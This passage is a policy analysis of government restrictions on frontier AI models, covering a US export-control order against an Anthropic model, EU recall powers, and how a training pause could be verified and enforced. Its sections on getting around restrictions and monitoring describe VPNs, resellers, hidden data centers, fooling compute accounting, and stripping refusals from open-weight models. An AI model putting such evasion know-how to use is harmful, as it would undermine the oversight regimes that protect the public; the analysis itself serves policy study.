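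### Export-control law as a recall power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company exports civilian technology that has military uses. Giving the technology to a foreigner within the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company through a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies Lutnick's letter as one.

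Lutnick relied on rules against helping the military intelligence services of specific countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported attack capabilities give some factual basis for concern about helping such services. But it describes the order's license requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as "without precedent".

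Whether answering a prompt counts as an export is also unsettled. A user in Toronto receives text, while the model's weights stay on a server. In 2009 the department advised that renting computing capacity to foreign customers is not in itself an export. If a court applied that reasoning to AI, export controls would cover sending the weights abroad, and perhaps answers containing controlled technical information, but not ordinary use.

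An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, so a court may never rule on that argument. Such cases are hard to win because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The customer would have to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

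A developer that challenged the order in court might win, but even a legally doubtful order can keep a model off the market for weeks while a judge considers it. If the developer is going to replace the model within months, that delay may achieve most of what officials want.

### What customers, allies and Anthropic lost

There are no public figures on how many people stopped using Anthropic's products during the 18 days, which models they used instead, or how much revenue the company lost. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but that is probably the number who had access to it rather than the number who used it.

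Subscribers had the clearest documented loss. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra cost for 14 days, until 22 June, but users got less than four of those days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for another week, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit. Business customers who paid by use lost access to the model.

The Next Web reports that the freeze sent paying customers elsewhere, but gives no numbers. The easiest substitute was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 users were already getting for flagged requests. Customers could also switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most could not use the newer GPT-5.6, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit its release too. This limit on its strongest rival's best model probably reduced Anthropic's losses.

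The timing also kept the disruption small, because few companies can have rebuilt important software around a model that had been on sale for three days. If the government had withdrawn a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, their staff would have had to test a replacement and rewrite instructions while work piled up. The shutdown of Fable 5 is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption recalling an established model would cause.

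For Anthropic, the larger commercial risk was to its planned sale of shares. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and Bove points out that they would now have to consider whether the government might switch Anthropic's models off again. Nobody has measured how much this worried them. In July, Anthropic abandoned its plan to remove Fable 5 from its more expensive subscriptions. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to competition, mainly from GPT-5.6. That competition would have come without the shutdown, so the decision is weak evidence of the shutdown's effects.

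The public record on allied governments is even thinner, and no account shows which ones lost access or what harm that did. The order made no exception for allies, so it covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American organizations got it, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its foreign partners. Those partners were using such models to find weaknesses in their own software, so the delay may have left them less secure.

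Allies still learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects such decisions to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use advanced AI without depending on another government's permission. The intelligence firm Stratfor warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that restrictions of this kind could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Eighteen days is too short to show whether foreign customers have acted on that lesson.

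### Executive Order 14409 and de facto licensing

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the basis for the voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyberattack skills. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

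A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered. If it is, the review can last up to 30 days, and the developer may work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for the review, and that an even earlier one would have made participation mandatory.

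The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may not be long enough to find the dangers. Government systems that hold sensitive details about models also give hackers a new target.

The shutdown made the scheme look much less voluntary. Adam Conner calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The action did contradict the order's spirit, but the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, so a developer cannot rely on the disclaimer to protect a model once it is on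 sale.

OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, seems to have drawn that conclusion. On 26 June, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said publicly that this was "at the request of the US government" and that he had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. No law had required OpenAI to wait those 12 days.

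In August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but it did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same on 13 October. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments.

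Critics describe this combination of a secret framework, informal requests and the threat of export controls as de facto licensing. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had already used similar words about the voluntary review itself in its critique of the order. Just Security argued that the courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. But courts can block a requirement much more easily than an informal request that a company is afraid to refuse.

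The term "licensing" describes the effect on developers better than it describes the procedure. Anthropic released Fable 5 without anyone's permission, which it could not have done under a true licensing system. Developers also lack protections that a licensing law would give them: a published standard, a deadline for decisions, and reasons for refusal that they could contest.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favoritism. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let it punish companies it was in a dispute with. There is no proof that the dispute with Anthropic caused the shutdown, and Amazon's report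 gave officials a separate reason to act, but neither Anthropic nor the public can check which reason mattered more.

Some secrecy makes sense because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face a review. Conner proposes that Congress give presidents temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review, and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has asked for something similar. People who disagree about the danger of Fable 5 could support such a law because it would make justified orders harder to overturn while also limiting a president's ability to issue arbitrary ones.

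### The European alternative

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market, or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If a company does not comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million.

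The Commission would normally start by demanding documents. If these were not enough, or if it suspected a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it could evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert. The Commission could then open a dialogue with the company and make any safety commitments the company offered binding. Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached a similar arrangement in June, but only after the model was offline.

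| | US order against Fable 5 | EU powers under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Export-control law, written mainly to control technology going abroad | A statute written for AI |
| Procedure | Private letter with immediate effect and no explanation | Documents, evaluation and possibly dialogue; the company gets reasons and normally at least 10 working days to respond |
| Appeal | Lawsuit on narrow grounds, or an internal appeal to an official who works for Lutnick | EU courts, which can suspend a measure but do not do so automatically |
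| Speed | Same day | Probably weeks or months, though the Commission can act before a hearing if the matter is urgent |
| Reach | Foreign nationals anywhere; in practice, every user | The EU market |

If the Commerce Department had given Anthropic 10 working days to respond, as the EU normally would, Anthropic would have had from 12 June until 26 June. It could have presented its tests of rival models before losing any customers, and there might have been no shutdown. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers would have had two more weeks to use it. The EU's exception for urgent cases is meant to avoid that delay, but it also lets officials skip the hearing when they are most likely to be wrong.

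The EU's procedure looks better as written, but the power is only a few months old, and nobody knows how quickly the Commission would use it. Withdrawing an American model from Europe would also leave European companies with weaker tools while their competitors elsewhere kept the better model. The US government can often avoid this problem, but it gives the Commission a reason to hesitate even when it has a strong case.

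### What gets around a restriction

Any order also has to work against people who want to keep using the model. Different kinds of restriction fail for different reasons.

| Obstacle | What it weakens | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Users abroad | Bans on foreigners without identity checks; orders by a government that has no hold over the developer | A complete shutdown by the developer; access for approved customers only |
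| Resellers | Checks that only the developer carries out | A shutdown wherever the model runs; a duty on every reseller to check its users |
| Virtual private networks | Blocks based on location | A complete shutdown; checks on identity |
| Rival models | Orders against one model | Rules for every model with the same ability, as far as the government's authority extends |
| Open weights | Any attempt at recall | A ban before publication; limits on companies that host or use the model |

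**Foreign users** were the target in June, but a website can't detect a visitor's nationality. It can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, but blocking by location would have missed a French engineer working in Boston and might have blocked an American on holiday in Paris. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but every user would have had to prove their identity, which is a considerable loss of privacy to prepare for an order that may never come.

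Businesses can also rent Fable 5 from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and build it into their own apps. If a law firm uses one of these apps, Anthropic may see only the app company's account, not who typed the question. An order to exclude foreigners would then work only if every company in the chain checked its own users, while a complete shutdown would not require those checks.

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server in another country, so websites receive that server's address instead of the user's. VPNs would weaken an EU withdrawal more than they weakened the American order. If a developer switched a model off only in Europe, a programmer in Berlin could still reach it through a server in New York. Some Italians reportedly used VPNs this way when their data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Large companies would mostly obey the block, since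 they sign contracts and can be fined. A location-based restriction would therefore stop most business use but not determined individuals, who are more likely to be the people the government is worried about.

Restrictions on what a model will do depend less on who or where the user is. A classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks works the same way for a user in Berlin, a reseller's customer, or someone behind a VPN, because it screens the request, not the user. It also leaves harmless uses available. Its weakness is jailbreaks, over which the Fable 5 dispute began. If the flaw was minor, a government could order a developer to strengthen its classifiers and let it keep selling the model in the meantime.

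Removing a single model does less good and less harm when rival models are available. Taking Fable 5 away does not prevent an attack if the attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5, and a programmer loses little if they can do nearly the same work with Opus 4.8. An order against one model therefore matters most when that model is far ahead of the others, and the order's effect usually lasts only until a competitor catches up. The government could extend the order to every model with the same ability, but it has little power over a Chinese developer with no American business to lose.

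Models with open weights are the hardest to take off the market. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, a government can order websites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to run the model, and punish businesses that use it. It could also restrict particular uses, including the firm-level automation that some people want to slow down. The largest models need expensive hardware, so these measures would cut off most ordinary users. But they would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group that has its own copy and chips. Either could also train away the model's refusals or run it without any classifiers.

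A government can therefore fully restrict an open-weight model only before its weights are published. It would have to judge the model without evidence from public use. In the United States, the review designed for that stage is voluntary, and no American review binds a developer such as China's Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

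## Can a training pause be verified and enforced?

A government that wants to stop a dangerous model before its release has to know about the training run that would produce it. Inspectors could already check large, known data centers if the owners let them in. Most of the equipment for doing this without learning a company's secrets is still at the research stage. Small hidden data centers are much harder to rule out, and they become more useful to someone evading a pause as training methods improve.

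*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared computers are used as their owners say and confirming that nobody is using undeclared ones. The study is a working paper from the research organization RAND and had not been formally peer reviewed. Inspectors would need to take four steps.

| Step | What inspectors check | Usable in 2026 | Still research | What it reveals |
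|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Who owns which AI chips, and where | Company reports, chipmakers' sales records | Reliable ways to find every chip already sold | A country's total computing power |
| Count and inspect | That the declared chips are there and stay there | Site visits, cameras | Chips that securely prove their own location | Site layouts, or only a rough location if the chip reports it |
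| Confirm use | That the chips are not training a forbidden model | Inspectors with access to code and logs | Network taps, sensors, trusted places to re-run work | Possibly code, data and weights; much less if the new devices work |
| Look for undeclared sites | That nobody has hidden chips | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Better lie detection | Little about declared models, but spying may uncover other secrets |

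### Declaring and counting chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centers, because a developer can link many small sites into one training run, and only a few companies make the chips. Scher and colleagues would also trace chips sold before the agreement, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and intelligence. They think voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each of the two main powers would assume the other was hiding chips.

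Small gaps in the records matter a lot. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At 2025 prices, $100 million buys about 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four days.

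Once a country has declared its chips, inspectors can count them and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately. A more ambitious option is to verify each chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracts it can have another device answer from the approved location.

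Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, meant to stop smuggling to China, would allow tracking by site inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the claim depends on his word. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

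The act would be a useful start, but it has two gaps as a basis for a pause. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's March text calls for "periodic" audits and does not say they must be unannounced, so an operator could move hidden chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the observation is sound. The text also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not produce the count China would most want to see, that of chips in American data centers.

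### Confirming what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show whether they are training a model. One way to check is compute accounting, in which the operator records everything its chips did and shows that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. The accounting has to be very precise. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for all but 100,000 of them, the missing 1.4% is enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and three such months would exceed the MIRI ceiling.

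Inspectors could check an operator's records by re-running some of the declared work and comparing the results. But the operator would have to hand over its code and weights, so this would require a computer that both sides trust, and nobody has built one that would satisfy two rival governments. Power meters would expose less confidential information, but an operator determined to cheat may be able to make one kind of work look like another. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use because much of its computing goes into having the model attempt tasks.

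A cruder method is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. That link can carry text answers but is too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. This would work well against the biggest runs, and the inspector would not need to see any code. But one group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months, so enforcing a ceiling that low would require smaller groups or additional checks.

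*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents the most detailed recent design. A device would sit on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. For each message, it would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the messages. Later, the inspector would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the declared work and check whether it produces the same output.

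Random checks make this practical. If the operator misreports a fraction *p* of its records, *k* checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 1 record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. The device also rewrites spare fields in the messages and changes their timing, because an operator could hide information in either. Optical splitters let the operator watch everything sent to the inspector, so neither side has to trust a processor the other side made.

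This is an elegant answer to the problem of secrecy, but so far it is only a schematic. It is meant to stop anyone from getting a secretly trained model or its answers out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the training run. It also works only if guards stop people from carrying out storage devices or setting up a hidden radio link. The design leaves the re-running itself to other researchers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, a small sum given what it could make possible.

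Baker and colleagues propose combining technologies like these with information from people. Their six layers of verification are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each layer could in principle expose a violation by itself. Baker's group expects that violators could evade the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress, but the layers that rely on people need little preparation. Until the technology is ready, governments can largely compensate by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors would then learn more secrets, which a company would reasonably fear if the inspectors came from a country with a rival developer.

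### Looking for undeclared sites

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers secret data centers the hardest problem. None of the devices above helps with a building that inspectors do not know about. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective at finding one.

The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people has 18%. Real participants would not act independently, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them. But rewards and protection for whistleblowers can raise the odds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid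 out more than $2 billion since 2010. A bill that the US Senate passed in May would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling. For someone exposing a secret government project, asylum that extends to their family might matter more than money.

Inspectors need the right to follow up on a lead. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. If a pause relied on a similar power, governments might be reluctant to accuse each other until they were almost certain.

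### Limits on chips and electricity

Governments can also make violations harder by restricting access to advanced chips, an obvious target because so few companies make them. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would require exporters to get a license for chips above one power threshold and ban sales of chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. Sacks, then a White House adviser, opposed the bill and shared a post saying it would limit the president's options in dealing with China. By December, Congress was preparing to pass export limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Nvidia had stopped selling even its licensed H200 chips to China.

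Export controls make a pause easier to verify by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But they also mean asking Beijing for restraint while keeping it short of chips, which is the problem with Amodei's plan. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could avoid this problem by allowing more sales and forbidding only dangerous uses, if inspectors could verify how buyers used their chips.

A government could also slow AI by limiting data centers' access to electricity, and Texas has shown how quickly it can do so. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until the agencies had completed an audit, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Large users, mostly data centers, had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand.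 Abbott wanted to protect the grid, the water supply and local communities, not to slow AI, and he praised the investment that data centers bring. Two weeks later, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the plans for the audit.

Governor Abbott's pause on data center interconnections in Texas left existing data centers running, so it did not stop anyone from training a model. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order covered data centers of every type, including cryptocurrency mines, but might not apply to sites that generate all their own power or to about 50 counties outside the main grid. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* points out that a developer who did not want to wait could install gas turbines. It also says New York had already begun a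 year-long halt on similar projects in July.

Grid controls are also too coarse to catch a small violation. A 2025 Texas law sets special rules for users of 75 megawatts or more, which is enough to run 50,000 H100 chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored need only about 24 kilowatts, less than a supermarket uses.

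Control over the grid may be more useful for getting information. Some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Governor Abbott responded by threatening to deny a grid connection to any project that withheld details such as its owners and finances. A government that wanted developers to declare their chips could make the same threat.

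### Why a compute threshold decays

Even perfect inspection of large training runs would become less useful as algorithms improved. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a result that needs *C* FLOP today needs *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. The threefold rate is the estimate behind the MIRI draft, and the sixfold rate illustrates faster progress.

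| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold yearly gain | FLOP needed, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, training this model is illegal today but becomes legal after about two years and one month at the threefold rate, or after 15 to 16 months at the sixfold rate. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to train it falls below 10²² FLOP by the fourth year, and the MIRI draft requires neither approval nor monitoring below that level.

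Regulators could lower the compute ceiling every year, but they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and developers would have good reason to hide that. They would also have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run that takes 16 H100s today would take about 5 in a year and fewer than 2 in two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable even if it were possible. A pause of a year or two can therefore rely on a compute threshold, but a much longer one also has to slow algorithmic progress.

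### Verifying limits on research

Scher's June 2026 paper examines how governments could check compliance with such limits. It lists 28 methods and considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources.

Known companies are the easiest to monitor. An AI system could screen all their code and research documents for forbidden work and report only what looks like a violation, so human inspectors would rarely see trade secrets. Auditors could also work inside each company full time, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Automated screening is less intrusive, but somebody has to confirm that the system has access to all the code and documents and that nobody can get forbidden work past it.

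Research needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than 8 H100s provide. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice that much without monitoring, so many important discoveries would not require forbidden hardware.

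This is less damaging than it sounds, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret group would eventually want a big computer to test or use its ideas. The MIRI draft calls for checking monitored training runs for unfamiliar methods, which could expose the group at that point. Scher rates this check as especially valuable. It cannot stop a group that also has a large hidden data center, but it could keep most other groups from using their discoveries.

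AI systems that can do research would weaken the plan much more. A secret project now needs skilled people, who may quit or reveal it, but one that used AI systems as its researchers would need little besides chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore suggests preventing the development and spread of models that can automate AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That would be a severe restriction, because writing code is one of the main things customers pay for.

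Making the research a crime would deter many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%. A hundredfold fall in the compute needed would then take about 42 years instead of 4. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first.

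The paper does not say which research governments should forbid, and everything else depends on that decision. The methods also differ in their risk to civil liberties, which is low for whistleblower programs but high for software that records everything a researcher does on a computer.

### Gan's clock

A good inspection system also has to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's model, this becomes harder the longer a pause lasts.

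The follower in the model needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag because it can learn less and less from a halted leader as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower catches up after *T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the monthly rate at which learning from the leader closes the remaining gap. The variable *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from that learning to progress from its own research at the time of the halt. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, *T* is 12 months. In the full model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

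Now suppose both countries pause training but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later a follower breaks the agreement, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up, even though it starts just as far behind.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
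| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader has to detect the violation and respond within the time in the second column. If cheating starts in month 12, a detection system that takes 10 months is too slow, though it would have been fast enough at the start.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5 before subtracting the cost of monitoring. This is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by 3 for surviving with half of the strategic control, minus a 0.2 penalty for pausing. If both race, each gets 1.0. If one country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6.

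If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts its own program, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The follower gains nothing by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%, because at 32% its expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. If the leader has 12 months to catch the follower, monitoring has to find a violation within 31 months on average. If it has 5.74 months, monitoring has to find one within 15 months on average, which costs about twice as much.

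In Gan's example, pausing is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The monitoring required to deter cheating reaches that cost in month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than 1.5, so the countries would race instead.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
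|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
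| The leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race | 10.8 |

In the second row, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so at that point a cheater could not catch up before it ends, and the model no longer applies.

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It can make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A more equal relationship between the United States and China would therefore make a treaty harder to sustain, even though it might look like a better basis for one. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could begin an agreement.

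These months and the 81% figure follow from assumed inputs and are not forecasts or measurements. Gan says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost, the catastrophe probabilities and the growth in computing power to illustrate the model. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments from an AI Futures Project example. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end as early as month 12.4. A more reliable conclusion is that a pause needs faster detection over time if computing power keeps growing.

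The model also sets a low standard for success, because monitoring only has to deter a rational government. At that minimum level, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. To reduce this to 5% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 6.7, more than four times the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. Even if each spent its whole gain, a cheat would escape about half the time. People who fear that one violation could be fatal would want much cheaper monitoring or a way to stop the clock.

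In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows, so governments could stop it from shrinking by freezing hardware. Limits on chip production or new data centers would therefore help a long pause more than their effect on current training runs suggests. The Texas order is a small, accidental example of such a limit. Plan A is more exposed to shrinking response time because it combines growing data centers with a five-year pause.

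### Responding to a violation

Countries would first respond to suspicious evidence by asking for an explanation and an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. If that failed, countries under the MIRI draft would start with diplomatic pressure, including visa bans, and economic sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a vague phrase that could include sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike on a data center. The other countries could also resume training.

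Sanctions are the most credible of these threats because they do relatively little harm to the countries that impose them, but they work slowly. The United Nations imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear program in 2006, and the agreement limiting the program came in 2015. A government with less than a year to respond would need much faster penalties, such as immediately stopping chip shipments, but even that would do little against a country that already had enough chips.

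Military force could stop a project in time, but a threat to bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe. The government making it would have to think that letting the project continue was worse than risking nuclear war. Small countries would be easier to threaten, so the agreement might be enforced most harshly against the states that posed the least danger.

Gan's model relies on the threat to resume training. A government will carry out that threat only if racing is better than staying paused while its rival advances. In his example, racing is worth 1.0 and staying paused 0.6, so the threat is credible. But this depends on his assumption that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance rises above about 53% and the other numbers stay the same, staying paused is better, and a rival can cheat knowing that the government won't resume training in response.

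This is a problem for anyone who wants a halt because they think a race would probably kill everyone. If they are right, threatening to join the race makes no sense, and they have to rely on sanctions or force. The scenario behind Gan's model gives a race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When he uses that scenario's risks, the threat to resume becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and cooperation is worthwhile only until month 10.4.

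Gan also assumes that a finding is true and that everyone can see it. But the evidence might be a satellite image and a defector's story, and the accused government would deny everything. Countries could prepare by agreeing in advance on modest responses that take effect automatically on strong suspicion, such as suspending chip shipments until inspectors have visited. These may deter violations more effectively than a huge penalty that leaders will be afraid to use.

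### Enforcing a pause against one company

A government has much more power over a company in its own territory than over a rival state. It can search offices, question employees under oath, demand code and electricity records, and prosecute executives who lie. It does not need to negotiate access to a data center or persuade the other side to trust its equipment. Scher and Thiergart designed their verification methods to work against well-resourced states, and they say many would also work for domestic regulation.

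Some ways of verifying a pause are inexpensive. American executives already have to certify their companies' financial reports and can face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher suggests that several employees from different parts of an AI company should likewise sign statements that it is doing no forbidden research. An executive planning a secret training run would then have to persuade those employees to risk prosecution, and any of them could report the plan instead.

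Penalties for breaking a pause have to be large enough to deter companies. California's maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of its AI law is about the price of 32 H100 chips, and a company that expected to earn billions from a new model could treat it as a small expense. Criminal liability or losing access to its data centers would be much harder to dismiss. A company might still rent chips abroad, which its government could forbid but would find harder to check.

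The bigger weakness is that a government may not want to enforce its own rules. If officials believe that their country's security depends on staying ahead, they have a reason to overlook violations by their best company or to run a secret project themselves. American and Chinese leaders would therefore have little reason to trust each other's regulators to report that training had stopped. A domestic pause could begin without foreign inspectors, but if two rival governments agreed to pause, each would need to see some of the evidence for itself.

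## What pauses and restrictions do to AI firms and markets

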